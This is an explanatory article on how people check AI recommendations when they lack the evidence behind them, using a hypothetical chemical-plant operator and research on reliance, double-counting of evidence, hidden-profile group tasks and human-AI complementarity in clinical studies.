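# Checking AI recommendations when the user lacks the information behind them

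## What does it mean that a user cannot make up for what the AI knows?

Many AI systems advise people who make the final decision. A doctor might see a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer a risk score, and either can accept the recommendation or *override* it (decide against it). This arrangement assumes that the person can judge the advice. But the recommendation often rests on evidence the person has never seen, and sometimes nobody can get that evidence before the decision is due.

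In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI monitors several hundred sensors and recommends that the operator on duty shut a valve because the pressure readings suggest that a pipe is about to fail. Shutting the valve unnecessarily would lose a day's production, but leaving it open could injure people if the pipe is failing.

In one version of the case, the operator looks at a gauge on the pipe and knows whether the recommendation makes sense.

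In another version, the gauge is at the far end of the site. The operator can send a colleague to read it, but that takes an hour, and the pipe may burst in the meantime. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models this situation mathematically. A decision maker hears the AI's advice, revises his belief, decides how much further information to buy, and then acts. The advice therefore affects how much checking seems worthwhile, and an operator whom the AI has nearly convinced may send nobody.

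In the last version, the pipe runs inside a sealed casing and there is no gauge, so the user has nothing to look at. He has one minute and nobody to ask. This is the only version in which he cannot make up for what the AI knows.

All three versions contain an *information asymmetry*, meaning that one member of a team holds evidence relevant to the decision that another member lacks. To *compensate* is to make up for missing evidence with evidence of one's own, or to get the missing evidence before the decision is due. The operator can do this when he has a gauge or a colleague, but not at the sealed pipe, even though the team as a whole has the readings. The US National Academies made the general point in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) that it is not enough for some members to hold information if the member who needs it does not have it.

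The user depends instead on the *fidelity* of the recommendation, meaning how accurately it reflects the AI's evidence and the user's goal. It can fail to reflect either one. The AI might recommend a shutdown even though its readings are normal, or recommend leaving a valve open because its training rewarded output, when the operator cares most about preventing injuries. A faithful recommendation can still be wrong, because a sensor may have drifted and made a shutdown look necessary when it isn't.

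"Fidelity" is not a standard term in this sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, uses "AI fidelity" differently, to describe whether participants worked with an actual AI (15 studies) or a simulated one (7).

### Missing evidence, missing skill and unknown quality

Two advisers can disagree because they started from different evidence, or because they processed the same evidence differently. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, 2025) make this distinction between people and AI systems, and call the difference in processing a *capability asymmetry*. Suppose the plant installs a screen that shows the operator the full vibration spectrum of the sealed pipe. If he has never learned to read a spectrum, having the same evidence as the AI doesn't help him.

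Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, studied this kind of ignorance in an experiment where an AI named the species of uncommon birds in photographs. The researchers left out birds such as the red-winged blackbird, whose name anyone could check against the picture. Participants could see the whole photograph but still could not judge the AI's answer. The researchers define "knowledge imbalance" by results, as a situation in which the AI alone is substantially more accurate than the user alone. That definition would also cover the sealed pipe, although the operator there may know how to read a pressure gauge and just not have one.

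A third kind of ignorance is not knowing how accurate the AI system is. A user may not know, for example, whether it is right nine times in ten or six. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants a pool of ten AI systems, some of poor quality, and let them either delegate each decision to a system of their choice or decide alone. Participants who were told nothing about the systems' quality used the AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common.

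The three call for different remedies:

| What the user lacks | In the plant | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about this case | No gauge on the pipe | The reading, or other evidence that bears on it |
| Skill to interpret the evidence | A vibration spectrum he cannot read | Training, an expert, or a different division of the work |
| Knowledge of the system's quality | No idea how often the AI is right | Test results or a track record |

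*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes an experiment on missing evidence. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a scripted "AI". Some saw *contextual information*, meaning facts about the situation (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry) rather than about how the AI reasons. Others saw none. In the part of the study where the advice was right only 60 per cent of the time, participants with the contextual information followed wrong advice less often. However, they could use this information because the researchers had designed the errors so that novices could detect them. Having more to look at would have helped little with the birds.

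Gomez and her colleagues divided the work differently by letting participants pick out the bird's visible features, which the AI then used to make its prediction. Participants became more willing to agree with the AI and viewed the collaboration more favorably, but these changes are a gain only when the AI is right.

When Erlei and colleagues showed participants each system's accuracy, decisions improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But participants in a condition with complete information about quality still delegated only about 58 per cent of predictions to systems with a 90 per cent chance of being right, and lost around 20 per cent compared with delegating everything.

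None of these remedies substitutes well for another. An operator who knows that the AI is right about pipes 90 per cent of the time still cannot tell from that figure whether it is right about this pipe.

### Who holds the evidence

In the sealed pipe example, the AI knows more than the user. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a driver whose car steers by lidar, a laser sensor whose measurements the driver cannot see. The user can also know things the AI doesn't. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the medical record has evidence that an AI trained on X-ray images lacks.

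The same researchers tested what a user can do with such an advantage. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with the help of an AI that had the address, the number of rooms and the floor area. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. The AI alone was off by $163,080 on average. Participants who worked with it but had no photograph were off by $160,095, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with the photograph were off by $148,009. The photograph gave them information they could use to correct the AI, and the operator at the sealed pipe has no such information.

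Each side may also hold private evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure what the AI's evidence *A* adds to the human's evidence *H* as

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where *v* is the reduction in expected loss that the best possible use of the evidence would bring. If the AI mostly repeats what the user already knows, the difference is small, however good the AI is by itself. People do not make the best possible use of advice, so the model subtracts a penalty for the way they actually use it. AI advice does harm when the penalty exceeds v(A | H).

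The penalty that Amin and colleagues study comes from *correlation neglect*, in which the user treats the advice as independent of his own evidence although both rest partly on the same source. For example, suppose the operator initially thinks a pipe is as likely to be failing as sound. He then hears an alarm that puts the odds of failure at 3 to 1. The AI combines the same alarm with one sensor reading and reports odds of 6 to 1. That is the right figure for all the evidence, because it already includes the alarm. If he treats the two figures as independent, he multiplies them and gets 18 to 1. Suppose shutting the valve is worthwhile only if the odds of failure are above 10 to 1. Without the AI, he would have left it open, which is also the better choice given all the evidence. With the AI's report, he shuts it, so the report made his decision worse even though it was informative and correct.

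How much this matters depends on how much the user's evidence overlaps with the AI's. In the model, even a user with this weakness gains from the AI when overlap is low. When overlap is intermediate, the AI does harm until it becomes capable enough. When overlap is high, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI becomes more capable.

An operator with no evidence of his own is a limiting case. His v(H) is zero, so the AI's evidence is worth its full value to him, but he has no information he could use to improve the advice.

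### What counts as doing worse

*Team performance* is the quality of the final decisions that the user and the AI reach together. Measuring it requires the *ground truth*, the correct answer established independently of both. In the plant, engineers might establish it by opening every pipe afterwards. *Performance degradation* is a fall in team performance below a stated baseline, which is the performance of the user alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI advice helps comes from using different baselines.

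Suppose the plant has 100 alarms in a year. The operator alone would make the right decision in 60, and the AI alone in 90. Working together, they produce the following:

| | AI right (90 alarms) | AI wrong (10 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 80 right decisions | 6 wrong decisions |
| Operator overrides | 10 wrong decisions | 4 right decisions |

The team makes 84 right decisions, 24 more than the operator would have made alone and 6 fewer than the AI would have. Anyone who compares the team only with the operator will report a success. His 14 overrides corrected four wrong recommendations and rejected ten right ones. When there are only two options, overriding makes the team more accurate than the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. This pattern is common. Across published experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*,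 found that teams performed on average 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

*Complementarity* means that the team performs better than either the user or the AI alone, so in the plant the team would need at least 91 right decisions. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 invented cases. The AI errs in 13 and the person in 15, but both err in only 5, so a team that always picked the better answer would make 5 errors. Their hypothetical team makes 9, fewer than either member alone.

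Nine errors in 25 is still a poor record. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that complementarity is a relative measure, so two bad decision makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. They also point out that it can be computed only afterwards, once the ground truth is known. An operator with a minute left therefore cannot use it to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

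*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, so it is judged on each case rather than on the total. Accepting a wrong recommendation is *over-reliance* (6 alarms in the table), and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance* (10 alarms). Raees and Papangelis stress that the user must be able to tell good advice from bad. Somebody who accepts everything from an accurate system may score well but is merely complying. In the plant, an operator who always complied would score 90, more than the 84 he scores using his own judgment. High team performance and appropriate reliance are therefore separate goals, and a designer may have to choose between them.

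At the sealed pipe, the operator has no evidence of his own to tell the ninety from the ten. The AI's stated confidence could help him if it had good *calibration*, meaning that it matched how often the AI is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the recommendations given at 70 per cent confidence should turn out correct. But he has to rely on the AI for this too.

### Why people have the final say

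Even if accepting every recommendation can beat the operator's judgment, there are reasons to give him a say. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility, so giving a human a prominent role keeps the chain of responsibility intact. Laws on human oversight, such as the European Union's AI Act, add a legal reason.

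Another reason is that the decision depends on values. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the purposes and standards an AI serves, even where they delegate execution, checking and routine decisions. The pressure readings can't determine how many lost days of production are worth one avoided injury. But the plant's managers can decide that in advance, and then the operator's presence at the valve adds little as far as values are concerned.

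The remaining reason is that people might catch errors, since they can grasp unusual situations in ways nobody has managed to codify. The case of the sealed pipe undermines this reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, cautioned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes, and that an operator can deal with exceptional situations only with enough time to react and a supportive interface.

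The form of the final say also matters. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until a human approves, from a switch, where the system proceeds unless a human steps in. If the operator spends his minute hesitating, the valve stays open if he is a gate and shuts if he is a switch, but he knows no more about the pipe in either position. Baum and Laux add that such a position is effective only if the person also has the capacities, the information and the authority to use it. The operator at the sealed pipe may well have the capacities and the authority, but he lacks the information.

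## When can people supply or recover the missing information?

Unlike the operator at the sealed pipe, most users have some evidence of their own or could get what they lack by asking somebody. To test how well people use their own evidence, researchers usually give them a fact that the AI lacks and measure whether their final decisions improve. To test how well people get information from each other, researchers divide the facts among several people, sometimes with an AI in the group, and measure how often they find the right answer by talking. People manage both to some extent, but rarely as well as the information would allow.

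### Evidence that the AI does not have

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, examined what happens when people hold contextual information that an AI lacks. The full results, which Hemmer and colleagues published in 2025, come from the house-price experiment described earlier. The AI was a model trained on most of a set of 15,474 houses. For each house they had to price, participants first gave an estimate of their own. They then saw the AI's figure, with a range to indicate its uncertainty, and adjusted that figure to reach a final answer. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 48 had a photograph of each house and 53 did not. Their average errors, against $163,080 for the AI alone, were as follows:

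| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The photograph was worth about $50,000 to people working alone but only about $12,000 to people working with the AI. Some of this drop is unavoidable. A large house on an expensive street usually looks expensive, so the AI's estimate already reflects part of what the photograph shows.

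Participants also missed much of the photograph's potential benefit. Hemmer and colleagues calculated how far the AI's average error would have fallen if every final answer had been either the person's first estimate or the AI's, whichever was closer to the true price. This is only a benchmark, since nobody could follow the rule without knowing the price. With the photograph, the error would have fallen by $61,970. Participants achieved $27,860 of this, or 45 per cent, but then lost a net $12,789 of that gain, chiefly on houses where the AI's figure was better than their final answer. Without the photograph, the possible reduction was $42,995, and participants achieved only 34 per cent of it. So the photograph gave people more reasons to depart from the AI and made them better at choosing when to do so.

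The circumstances were favorable because most people have some idea what makes a house expensive, participants could see the photograph while they decided, and the session lasted about half an hour. An operator with a minute to act may get less from equally useful evidence.

### Knowing what the AI has not seen

Useful evidence does little good if the user applies it in the wrong cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Jordan Tong and co-authors showed participants an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, and should have departed from its predictions in those cases and stayed close to them otherwise. Instead, they tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, giving it about the same weight every time. The researchers call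 this *naive advice weighting*, and found that it raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 lamps next month. The manager knows that a rival umbrella shop has just closed, which should add 50 sales, so she predicts 150 umbrellas. She has no extra information about lamps, but her hunch is 140. If she always averages the two predictions, she orders 125 umbrellas, which is too few, and 120 lamps, which is probably too many. No single weight is right for both products, because trusting the algorithm more would improve the lamp order but make the umbrella order worse.

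In a second experiment, participants learned which features the algorithm used, and their error fell by 25 per cent. This worked even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. With such a list, the manager can see that the algorithm uses the season and the price but has no data on competitors, so she knows that the umbrella forecast needs adjusting. The list also tells her which adjustments to avoid. If the algorithm already uses the weather forecast, raising the order because rain is coming would count the rain twice. (Seeing the names of the inputs is different from seeing their values, which would let her check the algorithm's evidence directly.)

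A third experiment steered participants away from averaging by asking them to use their private information only to decide how far to move from the algorithm's figure. Error fell by 34 per cent. In the shop, the manager would start from 100 umbrellas, add 50 for the closed rival, and leave the lamps at 100, rather than make a complete forecast of her own.

Telling people what information a model lacks does not always help. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) recruited 664 people to predict house prices with a model's help. Some were prompted to think about features that could affect the price but that the model did not have. People who saw these prompts while deciding were more likely to combine the model's figure with their own judgment, but their predictions were no more accurate.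 Among participants with little experience of browsing homes, training that made them more aware of such features reduced accuracy. Reminders during the task about which specific features the model lacked offset this harm.

A likely explanation for the difference is that people also need to know how much the missing feature affects the outcome. The shop manager can roughly estimate the effect of a rival's closure. Someone who has never looked at house prices may not know how many dollars to add for a feature the model ignores, so telling them about the omission may just encourage guessing. Even so, in every condition of the experiment, people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

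Outside the laboratory, users often do not know how their information differs from the model's. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews with workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. These workers hear the caller, while their risk model uses administrative records. They were unsure which information the model had and wanted the software to make this clearer.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tries a similar approach with explanations. In another house-price experiment, participants made an estimate alone and then revised it with an AI's help. With no explanation, the AI's help reduced their error by 5.96 percentage points. An ordinary explanation of the AI's prediction made no real difference (5.88 points). When the researchers added an explanation of the information the AI could contribute beyond the human's own,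 the reduction was 6.94 points. The gain was only about one point, even though the AI had plenty of complementary information to offer.

### When the AI's answer displaces the user's evidence

Seeing an AI's answer may lead professionals to make less use of other relevant evidence on the screen. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment in which radiologists evaluated chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers measured how closely the radiologists' assessments agreed with a fully informed benchmark.

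When radiologists worked without the AI, the clinical history brought their assessments closer to the benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw the history together with the AI's prediction, their assessments in those cases ended up further from the benchmark.

Part of the loss is rational. A history of fever and cough matters a great deal when the image is hard to read, but less when an accurate AI has extracted more from the image. A Bayesian reasoner, who weights each source by its precision, would therefore rely less on the history once the AI's prediction was available. The researchers calculated how much of the history's value such a reasoner would lose, and the radiologists lost about 2.6 times as much. As a hypothetical example, suppose the history improves assessments by 10 points without the AI and would still improve them by 7 with the AI under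 ideal reweighting. The justified loss is 3 points, but the radiologists would lose 7.8, so the history would improve their assessments by only 2.2 points.

A hospital is unlikely to solve the problem with simple rules that withhold the AI from certain doctors or in certain cases, because the loss appeared at all levels of diagnostic ambiguity and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled. The radiologists remained active, so laziness does not seem to be the cause, but they engaged less with the history and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

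In another experiment with radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that contextual information improved performance, that AI predictions did not always do so, and that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because a radiologist can move toward the AI's answer and neglect the patient's history, yet still move less far than the AI's accuracy would justify.

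The INSEAD paper concludes that the value of a person's contextual knowledge depends on when and how the person receives the AI's advice. For example, the radiologist could read the history and commit to an assessment before seeing the prediction. That might keep the radiologist from neglecting the history, but Hemmer and colleagues' participants also gave their own estimates first, and they still captured less than half of the available gain.

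### Facts that nobody holds together

In all these experiments, the user already had the extra evidence. Getting evidence from somebody else is difficult even when everyone in the group wants the right answer. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with *hidden profile* tasks, in which a group must choose among several options. Some facts go to every member, and these favor a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and the group can identify the right option only by pooling them.

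Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four group members must choose where to go in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, so it looks like the worst choice. But one member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

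Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and to groups of AI agents running on GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They compared accuracy before and after discussion with accuracy when everyone had all the facts from the start:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |

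Discussion helped the people close a little over half of the gap between what they knew separately and what they could work out from all the facts. The agents closed less than a third of their gap, although they did better than people when they had all the facts.

The agents' difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 3.7 per cent of the time after talking. When the researchers made each agent list all its information in its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent. Milder measures helped less. On the original three tasks, a prompt explaining that members might hold different information raised accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, and an instruction to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent. Longer conversations did not reliably raise accuracy, which was higher after 15 rounds than after 20.

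A simple procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7 per cent with free discussion to 80 per cent, even though nobody told the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Asking for an objection presumably helps because it gives agents a reason to mention facts that don't fit the emerging consensus.

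More recent models may pool facts better than these did. Of the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested on the full set of 65 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 67.1 per cent after discussion, compared with 98.1 per cent when it had all the facts. But better reasoning alone did not bring better pooling. Versions of GPT-5 did very well with complete information, but in groups they did not do much better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

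### An AI as a member of the group

These groups consisted entirely of people or entirely of AI agents. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) studied mixed groups by having 81 student teams choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the facts everyone received included all three of the best candidate's bad qualities and only one of the good ones.

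Teams of three people chose the right candidate 28 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Teams of three people and a chatbot that held all the facts were right 68 per cent of the time. When the chatbot replaced the third person and held only that person's share of the facts, teams were right 29 per cent of the time. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023.

Talking to the partly informed chatbot led teams to mention more of the unshared facts, 58 per cent against 39 per cent in the all-human teams. They also discussed the chatbot's own unshared facts at length, but they did not make good use of them. Even among the teams that obtained the chatbot's full list, only 5 of 22 chose the right candidate, compared with 18 of 22 teams whose chatbot had all the facts. All eight teams that succeeded with a partly informed chatbot had a member who preferred the right candidate before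 the discussion.

Zercher and colleagues explain this by *social validation*, people's tendency to rely on information that others can confirm. When the chatbot had all the facts, at least one team member could confirm each of them. When it had facts that no team member had, nobody could confirm those, and the teams trusted it less. The operator at the sealed pipe would be unable to confirm any reading that the AI reported to him.

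The experiment does not fully isolate this cause. The partly informed chatbot also recommended a wrong candidate, because its facts favored that candidate, so the teams had good reason to doubt its advice. Their mistake was making too little use of its facts, which were accurate. These teams also had two people instead of three. A current model might present its facts more persuasively or prompt its teammates to share theirs, but the people still couldn't confirm facts that only the AI had.

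An AI can also help by getting people to share what they know, even if it has none of the facts itself. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five people to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw one message urging everyone to share what they knew, and the rest had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The facilitators were meant to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information by engaging their least active members, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

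Sharing more facts may not be enough if crucial ones are still missing. In the emergency example, a group that learns about the river, the dam and the truck may rule out the bridge and then send everyone into the tunnel, because nobody has mentioned the fire.

### What compensation requires

A user's own evidence can help check an AI's recommendation only if it is independent of the AI's evidence, meaning that the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If a dial in the plant's control room displays the signal from the same pressure sensor the AI uses, it will match the AI's reading however far the sensor has drifted. A separate mechanical gauge on the pipe could reveal the error.

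The user also needs to know what information the AI lacks. Suppose a maintenance crew's pump test makes the pressure look abnormal, and the AI recommends shutting the valve. An operator who knows about the test, and knows that the AI has no access to the maintenance schedule, has good reason to override the recommendation. If the AI does have the schedule, its recommendation already allows for the test, and overriding it on the same evidence could leave a failing pipe open.

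Recovering missing evidence takes time and a way to ask for it. The teams in Zercher and colleagues' study had up to half an hour, and most still failed. The operator has a minute, so even a colleague next to the gauge can help only if he can reach her by radio at once. A user who receives only a risk score cannot ask for the evidence unless someone is available to answer questions about the score. The user must also have some idea of what to ask for, and members of a hidden profile group often do not, because the facts they share seem sufficient to make the decision.

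A user does not always need all four conditions. Participants with a photograph of the house had nobody to ask but did not need to, and an operator with no evidence of his own can still compensate if a colleague reads the gauge in time. The conditions also do not guarantee success. The radiologists had the clinical history available and still used too little of it. At the sealed pipe, the operator's only possible source is the AI itself. He could ask for its readings, but he would then be checking the recommendation against evidence from the same source.

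## Why does the team do worse, and by how much?

The operator at the sealed pipe cannot check the AI's recommendation, but he can still override it. How much worse the team does as a result depends on how often he overrides the AI when it is right and how often when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shut a valve, a short formula gives the size of the drop.

### The cost of overriding

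Let the AI be right with probability *p*. The user overrides it with probability *f* when it is right and with probability *d* when it is wrong. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, so

team accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d.

Here p(1 − f) is the share of right recommendations that the user accepts, and (1 − p)d is the share of wrong ones that he overrides. The team does better than the AI alone only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf, which means

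d/f > p/(1 − p).

Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator cannot tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. If he overrides 20 per cent of them, *f* and *d* are both 0.2, and team accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. In every 100 decisions, his overrides correct 2 errors and introduce 18. To match the AI's accuracy, he would have to be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, or 99 times as likely if the AI were right 99 per cent of the time.

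In the earlier example of a plant with 100 alarms a year, the operator could partly tell wrong recommendations from right ones. He overrode 4 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 90 right ones, so he was 3.6 times as likely to override a wrong one. That was far below the nine times needed to match the AI alone, so the team did worse.

The ratio d/f depends on how good the user's evidence is. Suppose the AI recommends shutting a valve, and the operator has a gauge that is correct 95 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's. If he overrides the AI whenever the gauge reads normal, he overrides 95 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of its right ones, so d/f is 19. This raises accuracy to 95 per cent if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, but lowers it to 95 per cent if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time. In the second case, the operator would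 do better to ignore the gauge or to treat a normal reading only as a reason to investigate.

The operator at the sealed pipe has no evidence, so he overrides correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rate (*f* = *d*). If the AI is right more than half the time (*p* > 0.5), overriding lowers accuracy by *f*(2*p* − 1), so his most accurate policy is to accept every recommendation. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, overriding a fifth of its recommendations lowers accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, while even perfect error detection could raise it by only one.

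Accuracy counts all errors equally, but the plant's managers may consider an injury 20 times as bad as a lost day of production. Suppose they do, and the AI recommends leaving the valve open with a 90 per cent chance of being right. A 10 per cent chance of an injury is worse than a 90 per cent chance of losing a day, so the operator should shut the valve even with no evidence of his own. But an AI that reflected the managers' priorities would already have recommended shutting it. A difference in harm therefore justifies overriding the AI without evidence only when the AI's recommendation doesn't already account for that difference.

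### The cost of accepting everything

A user who never overrides the AI makes all of its errors, so her accuracy is the same as the AI's. If she would be right 80 per cent of the time alone and the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, accepting every recommendation lowers her accuracy by 20 percentage points.

An operator can also do worse by accepting advice from an AI that is more accurate than she is on average. Suppose 90 of the plant's alarms concern old pipes and 10 concern newly repaired ones. The AI is right about 87 of the old pipes but only 3 of the repaired ones, or 90 of the 100 alarms. If the operator would have been right about 8 of the repaired pipes on her own, she makes five more errors on them by always accepting the AI's advice. She can avoid these errors if she knows that the AI is often wrong about repaired pipes, but if she knows only its overall accuracy, she has no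 reason to treat those pipes differently.

### How double-counting lowers performance

The override formula takes the user's mistakes as given. Amin and colleagues derive them from correlation neglect, the double-counting described earlier. Their detailed model is about estimating a quantity, such as the pressure in a pipe, with the smallest possible expected squared error.

In the model, the world contains many small, independent cues. The user has averaged some of them and the AI has averaged some, and *λ* is the share of the AI's cues that the user already has. Each source has a *precision*, the inverse of its variance, so a more precise source is more informative. The precision of what everybody knows beforehand is τ₀, that of the user's evidence is τ_H and that of the AI's estimate is τ_A. The user knows all these precisions, and his only mistake is to ignore the overlap. The expected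 squared errors are

person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Without overlap, the term 2λτ_A/T² is zero and the user combines the evidence perfectly. The table below applies these formulas to a case where the user already has two-thirds of the AI's cues and τ₀ and τ_H are both 1. Lower figures are better.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person with AI, ideal use |
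|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The user does slightly worse with the weak AI than alone, although it gives him some new information. With these values, the AI starts to help at a precision of 0.67. When it is as precise as the user, the team does better than either alone. The team keeps improving as the AI becomes more precise, but above 1.11 the AI alone does better than the team. Even a weak AI would help if less than half of its evidence overlapped with the user's, but the team could never do better than both of its members if more than three-quarters overlapped.

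The model's formulas imply that double-counting can raise the user's expected squared error by at most 12.5 per cent compared with working without the AI. A larger increase must have another cause, such as the user misjudging how good the AI is, a mistake the model rules out.

How much an AI's agreement should raise a doctor's confidence depends on how much their evidence overlaps. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient, a positive result means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both have, and their evidence is independent, two positive results mean an 83.1 per cent chance. If both relied on the same blood test, however, the AI's agreement adds little, and a doctor who overlooks this may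 start treatment believing the chance is 83 per cent when it is still near 6.5 per cent.

A more capable AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a new model draws more cues from the same pool, the share that the user already has stays about the same. In the plant, a better model using the same sensors would overlap with the operator's evidence about as much as the old one did. Adding a new sensor whose readings he cannot see would lower the overlap. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

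The operator at the sealed pipe has no evidence to count twice. If his precision is zero, the formula gives the team the same error as the AI alone. When such a user does worse than the AI, the cause must be something other than double counting, such as treating a hunch as evidence or misjudging how reliable the AI is.

### When a team beats both of its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a team must do to achieve complementarity, which they call synergy. They model only whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right, not how anyone reached them.

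Suppose the team keeps the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree. The team then beats both members if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half the cases where the team sides with the person against it (*human correction*), and the person is wrong in more than half the cases where the team sides with the AI against them (*algorithmic correction*). If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction guarantees algorithmic correction, so the team's success depends only on the person's overrides, and the condition is the same as the break-even ratio above.

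Real users sometimes abandon an answer even when the AI agrees with it. A doctor who sees her own diagnosis on the screen may still change it. The change helps if the shared diagnosis was wrong and hurts if it was right. The general result of Campagner and colleagues therefore requires the net gain from each kind of correction to exceed the net loss from such changes.

They compared these conditions with data from seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the override formula to the studies' counts.

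| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | d/f | d/f needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
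| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

Only the last three teams achieved complementarity. In the other four studies, the clinicians improved with the AI's help but still did 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points worse than the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues describe these four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. This fits the ECG study, where clinicians corrected only 29 per cent of the AI's errors. It fits the knee study less well. The radiologists there corrected 66 per cent of the AI's errors, slightly more than the 63 per cent that endoscopists corrected in the colitis study with an equally accurate AI. The radiologists failed because they overrode too much good advice, rejecting 20 per cent of the AI's right answers, while the endoscopists rejected 10 per cent.

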